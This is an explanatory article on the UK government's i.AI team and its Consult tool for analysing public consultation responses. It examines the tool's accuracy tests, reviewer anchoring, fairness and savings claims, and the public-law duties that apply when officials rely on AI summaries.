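# Criticism of the UK Incubator for AI's government tools: accuracy, lawfulness and accountability

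## What does the Incubator for AI build, and who criticises it?

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) is a team of about 60 people in the UK government that builds AI tools for the public sector. Its best-known products belong to Humphrey, a set of tools for officials named after the senior civil servant in the BBC comedy *Yes Minister*. They include Consult, which finds themes in the public's answers to government consultations, and Minute, which transcribes and summarises meetings. Charities, researchers and campaigners have questioned whether tools like these are accurate, fair and lawful, and whether officials keep proper control of them. Much of that criticism concerns public-sector AI in general, and some of it is older than i.AI, so it may not all apply to the team's tools.

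### The team and its place in government

The government launched i.AI in November 2023 to encourage the use of AI across public services. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave the example of a trial of "AI red boxes", in which software would summarise and compile official documents in place of civil servants, according to ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team*. i.AI recounted in *Welcome to the i.AI* that the team started with 30 technical experts under Laura Gilbert, the head of data science at 10 Downing Street, and that Dowden soon announced another 40 posts. In September 2024, the team had reached a little over 60% of its target headcount, as Trendall (2024) reported in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*. It now has about 60 staff, most of them from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page.

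In its early history, the Incubator for AI can be confused with the Incubator for Automation and Innovation, also abbreviated to i.AI, which the Cabinet Office had from 2022. The latter's *About us* page lists an eligibility checker and other small pieces of software among its projects.

The team has changed departments more than once. After the 2024 election the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, brought the government's digital units into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He told MPs in published parliamentary evidence that i.AI was among them. According to the GOV.UK page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*, i.AI merged with three other bodies in January 2025 to form an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS) within DSIT. In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister. *The Moving Ministry* (Kattel, 2026) reports that science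 and innovation went to the business department, GDS to the culture department, and AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office.

It is not clear where this leaves i.AI. It belonged to GDS, but its purpose is public-sector AI adoption, and the official fact sheet, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not name it. Two weeks later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, was still asking ministers which DSIT teams had gone where, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). In early December 2026 the UK government's online roadmap for digital government still listed i.AI as part of GDS, which would put the team under the culture secretary. This is the best evidence available, but it is not very strong, because official web pages often lag behind a reorganisation.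 The team's contact address, for instance, still uses the Cabinet Office's domain, as it did throughout the team's time in DSIT.

### The Humphrey tools

Humphrey had five tools when ministers presented it in January 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government’s AI system ‘Humphrey’ set to review thousands of public consultations* (2025). They were Consult, Minute, Parlex, Lex and Redbox. Parlex searches and analyses decades of parliamentary debate, and Lex finds and summarises the laws relevant to an issue. Redbox was a chatbot that officials could use to summarise policy documents and draft briefings. Extract, which i.AI built with the housing ministry, came a few months later. It turns old planning maps and handwritten notes into digital data, and every local authority in England has been able to use it since May 2026.

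Redbox met a need for a while. When i.AI built it, the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, and civil servants had no comparable tool cleared for sensitive official material, according to *Redbox*, DSIT's public record of the tool. At its peak, 5,330 officials used it. Microsoft and other companies then added similar functions to office software that departments already paid for, and ministers decided to stop developing Redbox, as they explained in the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The team retired the code in December 2025. The Department for Business and Trade still has a version descended from Redbox, which Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, describe as so different from the original that it needed a new name.

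More closures followed. In a letter to MPs in spring 2026, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, listed Parlex and Redbox among the pilots that DSIT had shut, along with Caddy, a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers, and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. He wrote that widely available platforms had overtaken several of them, and that Consult and Extract would continue as tools with high public impact. Global Government Forum's report on the letter, *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), does not mention Minute or Lex. i.AI tried Minute with 400 users in 22 local authorities in July 2025 and has released its code, so other public bodies can run and adapt their own copies. Complaints about Redbox or Parlex now largely concern past use, while ministers want to expand Consult.

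### How Consult handles a response

In a public consultation, a government body publishes a proposal, invites anyone to answer questions about it, and considers the answers before deciding. The UK government runs about 500 a year. Tick-box answers are easy to count, but free-text answers take more work because officials or paid contractors have to read them one by one, sort them into themes and tally them. On its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, i.AI says the existing method takes months and costs up to £100,000 per consultation.

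Consult uses a large language model for most of this reading. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text that writes text in reply to instructions, or prompts. DSIT's *Consult* is the fullest official description of the tool. It is an algorithmic transparency record, a public form in which a UK public body describes an algorithmic tool, its uses and its risks. i.AI had also considered BERTopic, an older technique that groups texts by similarity. Users often could not understand the topics it produced or easily steer them, and it did not work well for giving one response several labels.

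Suppose the government proposes to restrict advertising for unhealthy food and asks, "Do you agree with the proposal?" A parent answers, "Keep the adverts away from schools by all means, but adults can choose for themselves. What would really help is cheaper fruit."

A model cannot tell what "the proposal" refers to without the consultation paper, so Consult's first prompt produces a longer question that makes sense on its own, typically with context from a summary of the consultation's aims. This step is called question expansion. Next, the model reads each reply and labels it by whether it agrees or disagrees with the proposal. The parent's reply partly agrees and partly disagrees. DSIT does not explain how the model should label a reply like that, although the following step depends on the label.

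That step is theme generation. Thousands of replies will not fit into one prompt, so the software uses the labels to group them into batches, and the model lists the themes (DSIT calls them topics) in each batch. The parent's reply might contribute "opposes telling adults what to eat" and "wants cheaper fruit". The lists overlap heavily, so a further prompt merges duplicates and near-duplicates into a single, much shorter list, and another rewords the remaining themes neutrally. "Opposes telling adults what to eat" would become something like "freedom of choice", which is one of DSIT's own examples. Supporters and opponents of the proposal can then come under the same heading, while the earlier label records which side each of them was on.

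Once the list of themes is finished, the model returns to the individual replies for theme mapping. It assigns each reply one or more themes from the list, or none, and gives a reason for its choice. It would probably assign the parent's reply "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". It could capture the remark about schools only if a theme for it survived the merging or an official put one back. The software also checks that the model's output has the right structure, but this check cannot detect a wrong theme.

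Consult relies on people to catch and correct wrong themes. The Scottish Government was the first to use the tool on a live consultation, about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Think Digital Partners' *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025) reported that officials checked and refined the list of themes before Consult sorted the responses into it. Officials can also correct the themes on a particular reply afterwards. DSIT calls the tool's output a guide, which civil servants may use in a consultation report once they have checked its quality.

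This is usually called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews an AI system's output before anyone uses it. The term doesn't specify how the person reviews it. When the UK government piloted a separate tool for analysing consultations, called CAT, reviewers in the live setting could see and amend the software's analysis, and evaluators then measured how far the original differed from the corrected version. Reviewers who work this way already have the software's answer in front of them when they read each consultation response. This is a different task from reading the response without it, and may be easier to do badly.

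According to DSIT's record, Consult uses GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and that the government runs through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. i.AI gave the model no extra training and worked only on the prompts. The record dates from 14 May 2025 and lists no update since, so GPT-4o is still the officially listed model, but Consult may now use another. The record also places Consult at the "pre-deployment" stage, with a limited number of test users. But according to the UK government's roadmap, the tool has been used in 38 live consultations across 10 departments, and the work for the Independent Water Commission alone covered more than 50,000 responses. The sequence of prompts is not specific to GPT-4o, so i.AI could have changed the model without changing the steps. The team's published tests rate Consult as roughly comparable with human analysts, but a result for one model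 does not automatically apply to its successor.

i.AI is not currently accepting new consultations. It keeps a waiting list for civil servants and plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

### The critics

The Public Law Project is a legal charity founded in 1990. It brings court cases, publishes research and briefs policymakers. It has long experience of judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy is wise. A department can therefore lose over a sensible policy if it reached the decision unlawfully, for example through a badly run consultation. The charity also maintains the Tracking Automated Government Register, which gathers information on automated tools across government.

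Public Law Project's criticism concerns government automation generally. In June 2023, five months before i.AI existed, the charity responded to the government's white paper on AI regulation. It welcomed the prospect of regulation but objected that ministers had given too little consideration to specific risks (Public Law Project, 2023). It wanted public authorities to use AI and automated decision-making openly, reliably, without discrimination and with proper authority in law. Its later briefing for policymakers warns of incorrect, unlawful and unfair decisions "at scale" and mentions health, social care and immigration as areas where public bodies are automating, but it doesn't mention Consult or i.AI. Anyone using this criticism against Consult would need to explain why it applies, since DSIT maintains that the tool makes no decisions.

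The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, established it in 2018. The institute has written about the public sector's use of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, and about AI transcription in social care. Minute does similar transcription work, but several companies sell transcription tools to councils, and a fault in one product is not evidence of the same fault in another.

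Open Rights Group campaigns on privacy, surveillance and free expression online. It approaches government AI mainly through data protection law. It opposed loosening the limits on automated decisions in the legislation that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Those rules apply nationwide, so objecting to them is not in itself an objection to anything i.AI has built.

The Consultation Institute trains and advises organisations that run consultations, and focuses on whether they run them properly. Of these bodies, it works in the field closest to what Consult does, but its standards apply equally to a contractor using a spreadsheet.

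Like the critics, DSIT acknowledges in its record for Consult that there are "some legal and process-based concerns" about bringing AI into consultations while making sure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". It says i.AI is working through these questions with government lawyers and individual departments.

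## How accurate and fair is the consultation tool?

i.AI tests Consult mainly by comparing the themes it assigns to a response with the themes an official assigns to the same response. The official's labels are the reference, although i.AI accepts that they are not correct in any final sense, because competent readers often disagree about what a respondent meant. On most of the published figures, Consult agrees with officials about as often as officials agree with each other. This is a good result for the tool. But in most of the tests the officials could see Consult's labels before they settled on their own, so the evidence is weaker than ministers have suggested.

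### How i.AI scores the tool

The simplest measure is how often Consult and a person choose exactly the same themes. It is harsh, since a response with three themes counts as a complete failure if Consult misses one. i.AI therefore also uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partial matches. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), i.AI's report on the Scottish cosmetic-procedures consultation, explains the score with an example.

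Suppose there are four possible themes, A to D. The reviewer marks a response with A and C, and Consult marks it only with A. Consult has found one of the reviewer's two themes, so its recall is 0.5. The one theme it did assign was right, so its precision is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision) = 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1) = 2/3

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A tool that put every theme on every response would have perfect recall but poor precision, and therefore a poor F1 score. i.AI calculates the score for each response and then averages the scores. It leaves out responses to which neither Consult nor the reviewer gave a theme, which probably makes Consult look slightly worse, because the two agreed on those.

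F1 treats all themes alike, so Consult loses as much for missing a passing remark as for missing the respondent's main objection.

### What the tests found

In November 2024 i.AI completed a comparison of Consult with two policy advisers, using a past consultation the advisers had worked on. Each adviser labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and i.AI marked their labels and Consult's against a senior adviser's. Consult chose the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time, and the two advisers did so 70–73% of the time. DSIT concluded that one adviser had outperformed the tool and that the other was comparable. This is generous to Consult, because even the lower-scoring adviser was eight points ahead, a gap that is probably not due to chance with about 600 responses. However, the two advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. They also made procedural slips, such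 as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, on 29 of 1,200 responses, while Consult made none.

The Scottish consultation drew about 2,000 responses. Six officials divided them up, read each answer alongside Consult's labels and corrected any labels they disagreed with. They left the labels unchanged on 60% of responses, and Consult's F1 score was 0.76. For comparison, Makinson and colleagues cite an earlier, unpublished evaluation in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other.

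When the Scottish officials made changes, they added themes more often (1,671 times) than they removed them (763 times). They disagreed with Consult most about "Other", the label for a reason that the list of themes did not cover. Consult used it 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", which means they had found a reason where Consult had found none. Respondents would probably resent this error more than any other in the test. Not all of the 793 were Consult's failures, because reviewers also used "Other" for replies that were simply negative and sometimes overlooked a theme that would have fitted. They later thought that Consult's first, longer list of themes had covered most of these responses, so much of the trouble may have come from shortening the list.

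The government's best-known accuracy claim comes from the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence in 2025. Consult agreed with "one or both" of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, according to the UK government, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to find a match, while each group had only one. i.AI explains on its *Insights* page that the 83% counts responses where at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as Consult.

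The 83% figure implies that Consult's average match rate with a single group was at most 69%. When Consult matched both groups on a response, the groups also matched each other, which happened on 55% of responses. Adding Consult's match rates with the two groups counts the responses where it matched both twice, so the sum can be at most 83 + 55 = 138, and the average at most 69%. This fits i.AI's own figures, in which reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged on 64–69% of responses. A fair headline would have been something like "64–69% against 55%". If 64% and 69% are the rates for the two groups, they also imply that the groups agreed with each other and against Consult on only about 5% of responses, which is stronger evidence for the tool than the 83%.

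The F1 scores from the water test compare one pair at a time, and they also favour Consult. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

The largest test is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which 125 people checked 87,738 answers to a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on changes to health and disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer and pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other, but the two figures come from different stages. The Incubator first had two reviewers check each of 17,000 answers, which produced the 0.710. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes before single reviewers did the checks that produced the 0.816.

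Results from another part of the same consultation suggest that Consult's score can vary greatly with the review stage. i.AI also ran Consult on replies that a campaign had collected through its own website. When two reviewers checked the same replies, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below the roughly 0.48 they scored against each other. At the later, single-review stage, Consult scored about 0.86. i.AI found this encouraging, but a score that nearly doubles between stages must depend heavily on something other than the difficulty of the replies, perhaps the wording of the themes or the reviewers' habits. Comparing Consult's score from one stage with a human score from another is therefore risky.

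### Reviewers who could see the answers

Consult scores above the human benchmark in the water and DWP tests, where reviewers appear to have worked from its labels, but below it in the 2024 comparison, where the advisers seem to have labelled the responses from scratch.

| Test | Consult and a person | Two people | Did reviewers see Consult's labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past consultation, 2024 | 62% identical | 70–73% (adviser and senior adviser); 62% (two advisers) | Apparently not |
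| Scottish cosmetic procedures, 2025 | 60% identical; F1 0.76 | Not tested | Yes |
| Water sector, 2025 | 64–69% identical; F1 0.79 and 0.82 | 55% identical; F1 0.74 | Apparently yes |
| DWP benefits, 2025 | 73% identical; F1 0.816 | 65% identical; F1 0.710 | Yes |

i.AI says that reviewers in the water test "made no changes" to Consult's suggestions, which implies that they could see the suggestions.

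Seeing the labels may have made reviewers more likely to accept them, especially on responses that they could reasonably have labelled in several ways. Even careful reviewers can agree more with Consult than with each other simply because they started from its labels. Suppose two reviewers each independently change Consult's labels on a third of the responses. Each agrees with Consult on 67% of responses, but they both leave the labels unchanged on only 44% (two-thirds of two-thirds). On the rest, they agree only if they happen to make the same change. Higher agreement with Consult is therefore consistent with good labels, but also with mediocre labels that the reviewers corrected inconsistently.

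Reviewers do sometimes overrule Consult. On the DWP campaign replies, they agreed with each other slightly more than with the tool, and the Scottish officials changed something on 40% of responses. But these officials worked fast, taking a median of 23 seconds per response. Answers that took 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words. Someone reading four words a second would need 12 seconds for that, leaving about 10 seconds to consider a list of 10 to 18 themes. This is enough time to confirm an obvious label, but not much to notice that a theme is missing.

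Results for CAT, the separate tool that the government piloted, suggest how much a test's design can affect the score. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 against labels that people had produced without seeing CAT's output, and 0.93 when people amended CAT's labels. The two figures come from different consultations, so seeing the labels may explain only part of the gap, and subtracting 0.18 from Consult's scores would be wrong. Still, a score from one kind of test cannot substitute for a score from the other.

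The 2024 comparison is the smallest and oldest of the Consult tests, and i.AI has changed the tool since. A blind test of the current version, in which officials label responses before seeing Consult's answers, would therefore be more useful than another large exercise in correcting labels. In September 2026 i.AI's *Site Map* listed four evaluations of Consult, all from 2025.

### Stable rankings and rare points

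i.AI argues that errors on individual responses matter little if the ranking of themes stays the same, since policymakers mostly want to know which views are common. In the Scottish test, Makinson and colleagues found that the reviewers' corrections had a "negligible impact" on the rankings. They illustrate this with a question where no theme moved more than one place and the top three themes "remain unchanged".

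The same three themes stayed at the top after officials corrected Consult's results, but their order changed. Consult had ranked theme A first, with 318 mentions, and theme B second, with 277. After the corrections, B had 329 and A had 250. A department that relied on Consult alone would have named the wrong view as the most common. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

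In the DWP test, themes moved by half a place in the ranking on average. i.AI left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, because a few extra mentions can change a rare theme's rank a lot. This rule is statistically reasonable, but on a question with 5,000 answers it excludes a theme that 249 people raised.

Rankings are even less informative about a point that only one person makes. Suppose a nurse tells the Scottish Government that its proposed wording would accidentally ban a treatment for burn scars. Consult could file the response under "concerns about scope", or give it no theme at all, without changing the ranking. Yet it might be the most useful response in the consultation, and overlooking it could cause legal trouble later.

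The Department for Transport is cautious about counting how many people mention a theme, for a related reason. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the share who mention a theme is not the share of the public who hold that view, and a common theme does not necessarily deserve more influence over the decision. In its internal guidance, the department prefers phrases like "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. CAT also searches separately for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights".

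The Independent Water Commission (2025) did use percentages in its published summary. Among 361 written answers about what the water system should achieve, it put "holistic water management" at 10% and "regulation and accountability" at 9%. These two are only a few answers apart, so modest relabelling could reverse their order.

The Commission had a safeguard for detailed arguments because its policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities sent outside the questionnaire. Someone who made an equally good point through the online form depended more on Consult and the officials checking it. Such people were a small part of the total, since about 48,000 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. The Commission considered two of those campaigns separately because their answers did not fit its questions.

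### Does Consult treat respondents fairly?

Officials who used Consult in Scotland thought it made the analysis less biased. One said it "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent". People who know a policy area expect certain arguments and may find them too readily, whereas Consult draws its themes from the responses. The advantage is plausible, but it is only the officials' impression, since i.AI did not measure their preconceptions with and without the tool.

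Consult could also introduce biases of its own. DSIT acknowledges that the underlying model may have learned biases from its training data, and that analysis of subjects such as race or gender "could reflect or amplify" them. It adds that the model may misunderstand specialist language and that its reasoning is opaque. A neutral-looking list of themes can also hide differences between groups. In a small example from the Scottish test, Consult produced a single theme for all protected characteristics (the traits, such as age, race and disability, that equality law covers). The officials split it up to see what respondents had said about each one.

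The DWP consultation was the first live one in which i.AI compared groups of respondents. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers chose "None of the above", meaning no listed theme covered the point, for 4.4% of responses in both groups and 5.8% of responses from people who preferred not to say. i.AI considers this difference too small to matter in practice.

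These results are reassuring for a consultation in which disabled people had a lot at stake. They don't rule out a problem for a smaller group, such as people with learning disabilities, because the average would hide that group's results. They also rest on reviewers who could see Consult's labels and may have missed the same errors in both groups. i.AI's reports on the Scottish and DWP consultations don't compare results by ethnicity, age or first language.

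Research on similar software gives some reason to check whether CAT's errors differ between groups of people. The Department for Transport cites work by Ashwin and colleagues (2025), who used large language models to label interviews and found that the errors varied with the interviewee's characteristics, though in no consistent pattern. In its own tests of CAT, the department found no systematic differences between demographic groups.

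Members of the public have had similar worries about Consult itself. For its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), the innovation charity Nesta brought together 144 people, broadly reflective of the UK public, to discuss the tool in small groups. Two-thirds agreed that it would benefit consultations, but many doubted that it could cope with regional slang, sarcasm or emotional language. In a related test by i.AI, Consult's list of themes was robust to spelling and grammar mistakes, according to DSIT, but the test used artificial responses. Sarcasm is harder to test this way because the artificial responses have to be convincingly sarcastic.

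### The savings claims

After the Scottish test, a minister cited its "promising results" and predicted that Humphrey would "cut the costs of governing", according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*. Later in 2025, the UK government described Consult as "at least as accurate and reliable as humans". It said that Consult had sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts had needed 22 hours to check the results. It also said the tool could help to save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year across government, which cost £20 million in staff time.

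The £20 million is an estimate of what the existing work costs, and no one has measured a saving of that size. Consult could save all of it only if officials spent no time on the analysis, which isn't how they have used the tool. In Scotland they checked every response, and they found agreeing the list of themes so demanding that Makinson and colleagues thought the process unsustainable for future consultations. DSIT found the main themes faster when it used i.AI's software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, but officials still had to read every response to write the report, according to *Insights*.

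The water figures also depend on how many answers the experts checked. At the DWP reviewers' median of 19 seconds an answer, the experts could check about 4,200 answers in 22 hours, a small fraction of those submitted. The Independent Water Commission describes the evaluation as covering a sample. Checking a sample may well be reasonable, but the saving then comes partly from people reading less, and its value depends on how accurate Consult is on the responses nobody checks.

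Some saving is still very likely. The Scottish officials said Consult had saved them a lot of time, and the Department for Transport estimates that CAT cuts the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation by 50–70%. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the evidence on AI and productivity in 2026. The obvious gap in the evidence on Consult is the cost of the tool itself. People in Nesta's groups asked what it would cost to develop and maintain. Nesta recommended in July 2025 that i.AI include those costs if it presented savings as a key benefit, and i.AI agreed. The government's announcement that October gave the £240 but no figure for building or maintaining Consult.

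## What does the law require when officials rely on AI analysis?

Ministers do not have to read consultation responses themselves, and usually decide based on a summary. Public law probably allows software to analyse some of the responses for that summary, as long as the legally relevant points still reach the decision-maker. The main legal risk with Consult is that such a point never reaches the decision-maker. DSIT's usual defence, that Consult makes no decisions, does little to address this risk.

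### Conscientious consideration

The basic rules come from a dispute over school closures in the London borough of Brent. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), the High Court accepted four requirements for a fair consultation, which lawyers call the Gunning principles:

1. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for the proposals to let people consider them intelligently and respond.
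3. It must allow adequate time for this.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

The Supreme Court endorsed all four in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). Haringey had consulted residents about cutting council tax support without properly telling them about the alternatives, such as raising council tax, and the court held the consultation unlawful. The case concerned what people need to know before they answer, and it gives much less guidance on how a council should read the answers, which is the step that Consult affects.

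Lawyers and consultation specialists differ on how much an AI summary can leave out before a department breaches the fourth principle. The Consultation Institute argues in *AI in consultation analysis* that if an AI tool has "mischaracterised or omitted what consultees said", conscientious consideration has not taken place, even if the department has produced a report. The article is about generative AI in general and does not mention Consult. The law firm Pinsent Masons is more lenient. In *How the UK public sector can avoid judicial review*, it says decision-makers need not read every one of thousands of responses, but an AI summary must be fair and give "sufficient prominence to the most important points".

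The strict view cannot be right if taken literally. Every summary omits something, and the people in i.AI's tests often disagreed about what a response said. If any mischaracterised response made a decision unlawful, few large consultations would have survived a court challenge even before AI. The Consultation Institute's practical advice is milder than its statement of the law, because a department could follow it and still leave out some of what people said. The institute tells public bodies to treat AI output as a first draft, check it against the responses, record the checks, and deal separately with coordinated responses that campaigners have written with AI.

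The institute also supports its warning with error rates from other kinds of work. Legal research tools invented information 17–33% of the time in one set of tests, and AI lowered the quality of data analysis by 12% in a public-sector experiment. Neither figure comes from software that sorts consultation responses, so i.AI's evaluations are a better guide to Consult, despite their faults.

The institute and Pinsent Masons would both treat a summary that leaves out an important point as a breach. The institute would apparently also treat a summary with many small errors as a breach, but Pinsent Masons probably would not. Neither cites a judgment on AI analysis of consultation responses, so both are predicting how judges would apply rules that earlier judges made with human readers in mind.

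### A response that fits no theme

Suppose a department proposes to switch off video calls on social media apps for under-16s after 10pm, and 12,000 people respond. Most write about sleep, parental authority or whether the curfew would work. One charity for deaf children asks for an exemption, because hearing teenagers could still ring each other after 10pm but teenagers who use British Sign Language need video to have a conversation.

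No theme on the list covers this. Consult might label the response "Other", or put it under "social connection" with responses saying that teenagers like talking to their friends. The second label is defensible, but a minister who reads that "a few respondents mentioned social connection" learns nothing about sign language.

In *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005), the Court of Appeal refused to treat ministers as knowing whatever their officials know. Officials must therefore pass on anything that the law obliges the minister to consider, though they would not have to forward the charity's response or report everything in it. They would almost certainly have to pass on the charity's point, even though only one respondent raised it, because it describes a disadvantage that the policy itself would cause to disabled people.

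Officials would only need to include a sentence or two in the minister's briefing explaining that the curfew would stop some deaf teenagers from having live conversations that hearing teenagers could still have, and that an exemption might solve the problem. The minister could then refuse the exemption, perhaps because apps could not tell who needed it. The refusal would probably be lawful if the minister had genuinely thought about it.

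If the point never reached the minister, the charity would have a good but not certain case. Officials might have spotted the same problem in their own equality assessment and included it in the briefing. Courts must also normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. A department would struggle to show this if the exemption was cheap and easy.

The charity is worse off if nobody has read its response. A human analyst who misfiles a response has at least seen it, and may remember it when a colleague raises the subject. A department can reduce the risk by having someone read every response filed under "Other" and every response without a theme, which is far less work than reading all 12,000. But this check would miss the charity's response if Consult had filed it under "social connection".

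### The equality duty and facial recognition

The charity's point carries so much legal weight because of the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. The duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between different groups. It governs how a body reaches a decision but does not determine the result.

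The leading case on the duty and AI is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force had used live facial recognition at public events to look for people on its watchlists, and research suggested that such technology was less accurate for ethnic minorities. As Pinsent Masons explain, the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty because it had not taken all reasonable steps to find out whether the developer had trained the software on unbiased data. The court did not find that the software was biased.

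South Wales Police also argued that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court did not accept this as an answer to the equality claim, partly because people also misidentify faces. The ruling matters for Consult because DSIT relies on human review in much the same way.

A court would probably expect less of a department using Consult than of a police force scanning faces. A false match can lead the police to stop an innocent person, while a wrong label in Consult has no direct effect on the respondent. There was also published evidence that facial recognition was less accurate for some groups, whereas i.AI's one comparison of groups in a live consultation found almost identical scores for disabled and non-disabled respondents.

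The equality duty covers everything a public body does, including consulting, so the law would still expect a department to make some enquiries about bias. DSIT has itself warned that the model could amplify biases on subjects such as race and gender. A department that knew of this warning and made no enquiries would be in a position close to that of South Wales Police.

Those enquiries can be difficult in practice. The government's 2026 consultation on children's lives online "asked very few demographic questions" because it was already long, according to DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026). If officials did not know which answers came from a particular ethnic group, they could not have checked whether Consult made more mistakes with that group's answers, and would have needed to test it on another consultation.

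Each department is also responsible for its own data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of using personal data. DSIT treats i.AI as only processing the data on the department's behalf. In *Bridges* the court also found fault with the police force's assessment, because it had not fully dealt with the public's right to privacy.

### Decisions by software and decisions with its help

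DSIT offers no appeals process for Consult because, it says, the tool makes no decisions. This is a good justification under data protection law.

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the main UK law on personal data, has required safeguards for significant decisions that use someone's personal data and involve no meaningful human judgement. The person must be given information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards would apply if a system refused a benefit claim without anyone looking at it, but not if a minister chose a policy after a consultation, even if they relied heavily on Consult.

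The human involvement must be meaningful. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the culture department, endorses that passage in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on an independent view. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November and had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

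The committee was discussing automated decisions in general. Its warning applies most naturally to software that scores or sorts individuals, such as benefit claimants. A minister who accepted Consult's themes without question would still have to choose a policy, because Consult does not choose one.

But the Gunning principles and the equality duty apply to decisions that people make. A minister who bans something without hearing of an important objection cannot defend the ban by saying that a human signed it. The government's better argument is that officials always check the themes and how Consult has sorted responses into them. Computer Weekly reported this assurance after the Scottish test, along with a plan to use the tool on major consultations "without officials manually reviewing every response individually".

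The plan is probably lawful on Pinsent Masons' reading, but it fits poorly with Consult's transparency record, where DSIT describes the tool as an initial stage of analysis before analysts do in-depth work. The less of that work officials do, the more the department's legal defence depends on how well Consult handles the responses that nobody reads. DSIT was still working through its legal concerns about AI in consultations when it published the record. Six months earlier, it had told an MP that it had issued no guidance to other departments on using AI to read or analyse consultation responses, according to Streetguide's *Parliamentary written question* (2024).

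### The duty to find out whether the tool works

Article 22C leaves a gap where AI influences a decision that a person makes. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule, the Tameside duty, can fill it. The duty requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need.

The duty takes its name from a case in Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools and so had to organise the selection of pupils at short notice. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensive schools instead. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The education secretary lost because he had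 not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection without the teachers.

Huq would apply the same reasoning to AI. An official who relies on an AI system should make reasonable enquiries about the facts of the case and about whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far those enquiries must go depends on the statute and on how much the official relies on the system.

Huq is mainly concerned with systems that recommend a decision, such as those that give officials a risk score, and Consult recommends nothing. But the Tameside duty fits Consult rather well because it is about information, and Consult supplies information on what the public said. If a minister had no idea whether a summary of 50,000 responses was reliable, it would be odd to say that the minister had taken reasonable steps to learn what the responses said.

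The difficulty is that the duty requires little. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case (2014), about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that the public body initially decides how far to enquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further enquiries would have been sensible.

A department could answer most challenges to Consult under this test by producing i.AI's evaluations. A claimant could make the fair scientific criticism that most of these evaluations were not blind, but that shows only that further enquiry would have been sensible. Huq's argument would be stronger if i.AI had replaced the model without repeating the evaluations, or if a department used Consult on material quite unlike anything in them, such as long technical submissions.

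The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the ordinary test is strict enough. As Huq reports, Craig suggests that courts should scrutinise AI-assisted decisions more closely where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, because the more an official relies on an AI system, the more a rational decision depends on the system's reliability. He can also point to *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that having the relevant information is more important when the decision-maker has a wide discretion. Ministers often have a wide discretion after a consultation.

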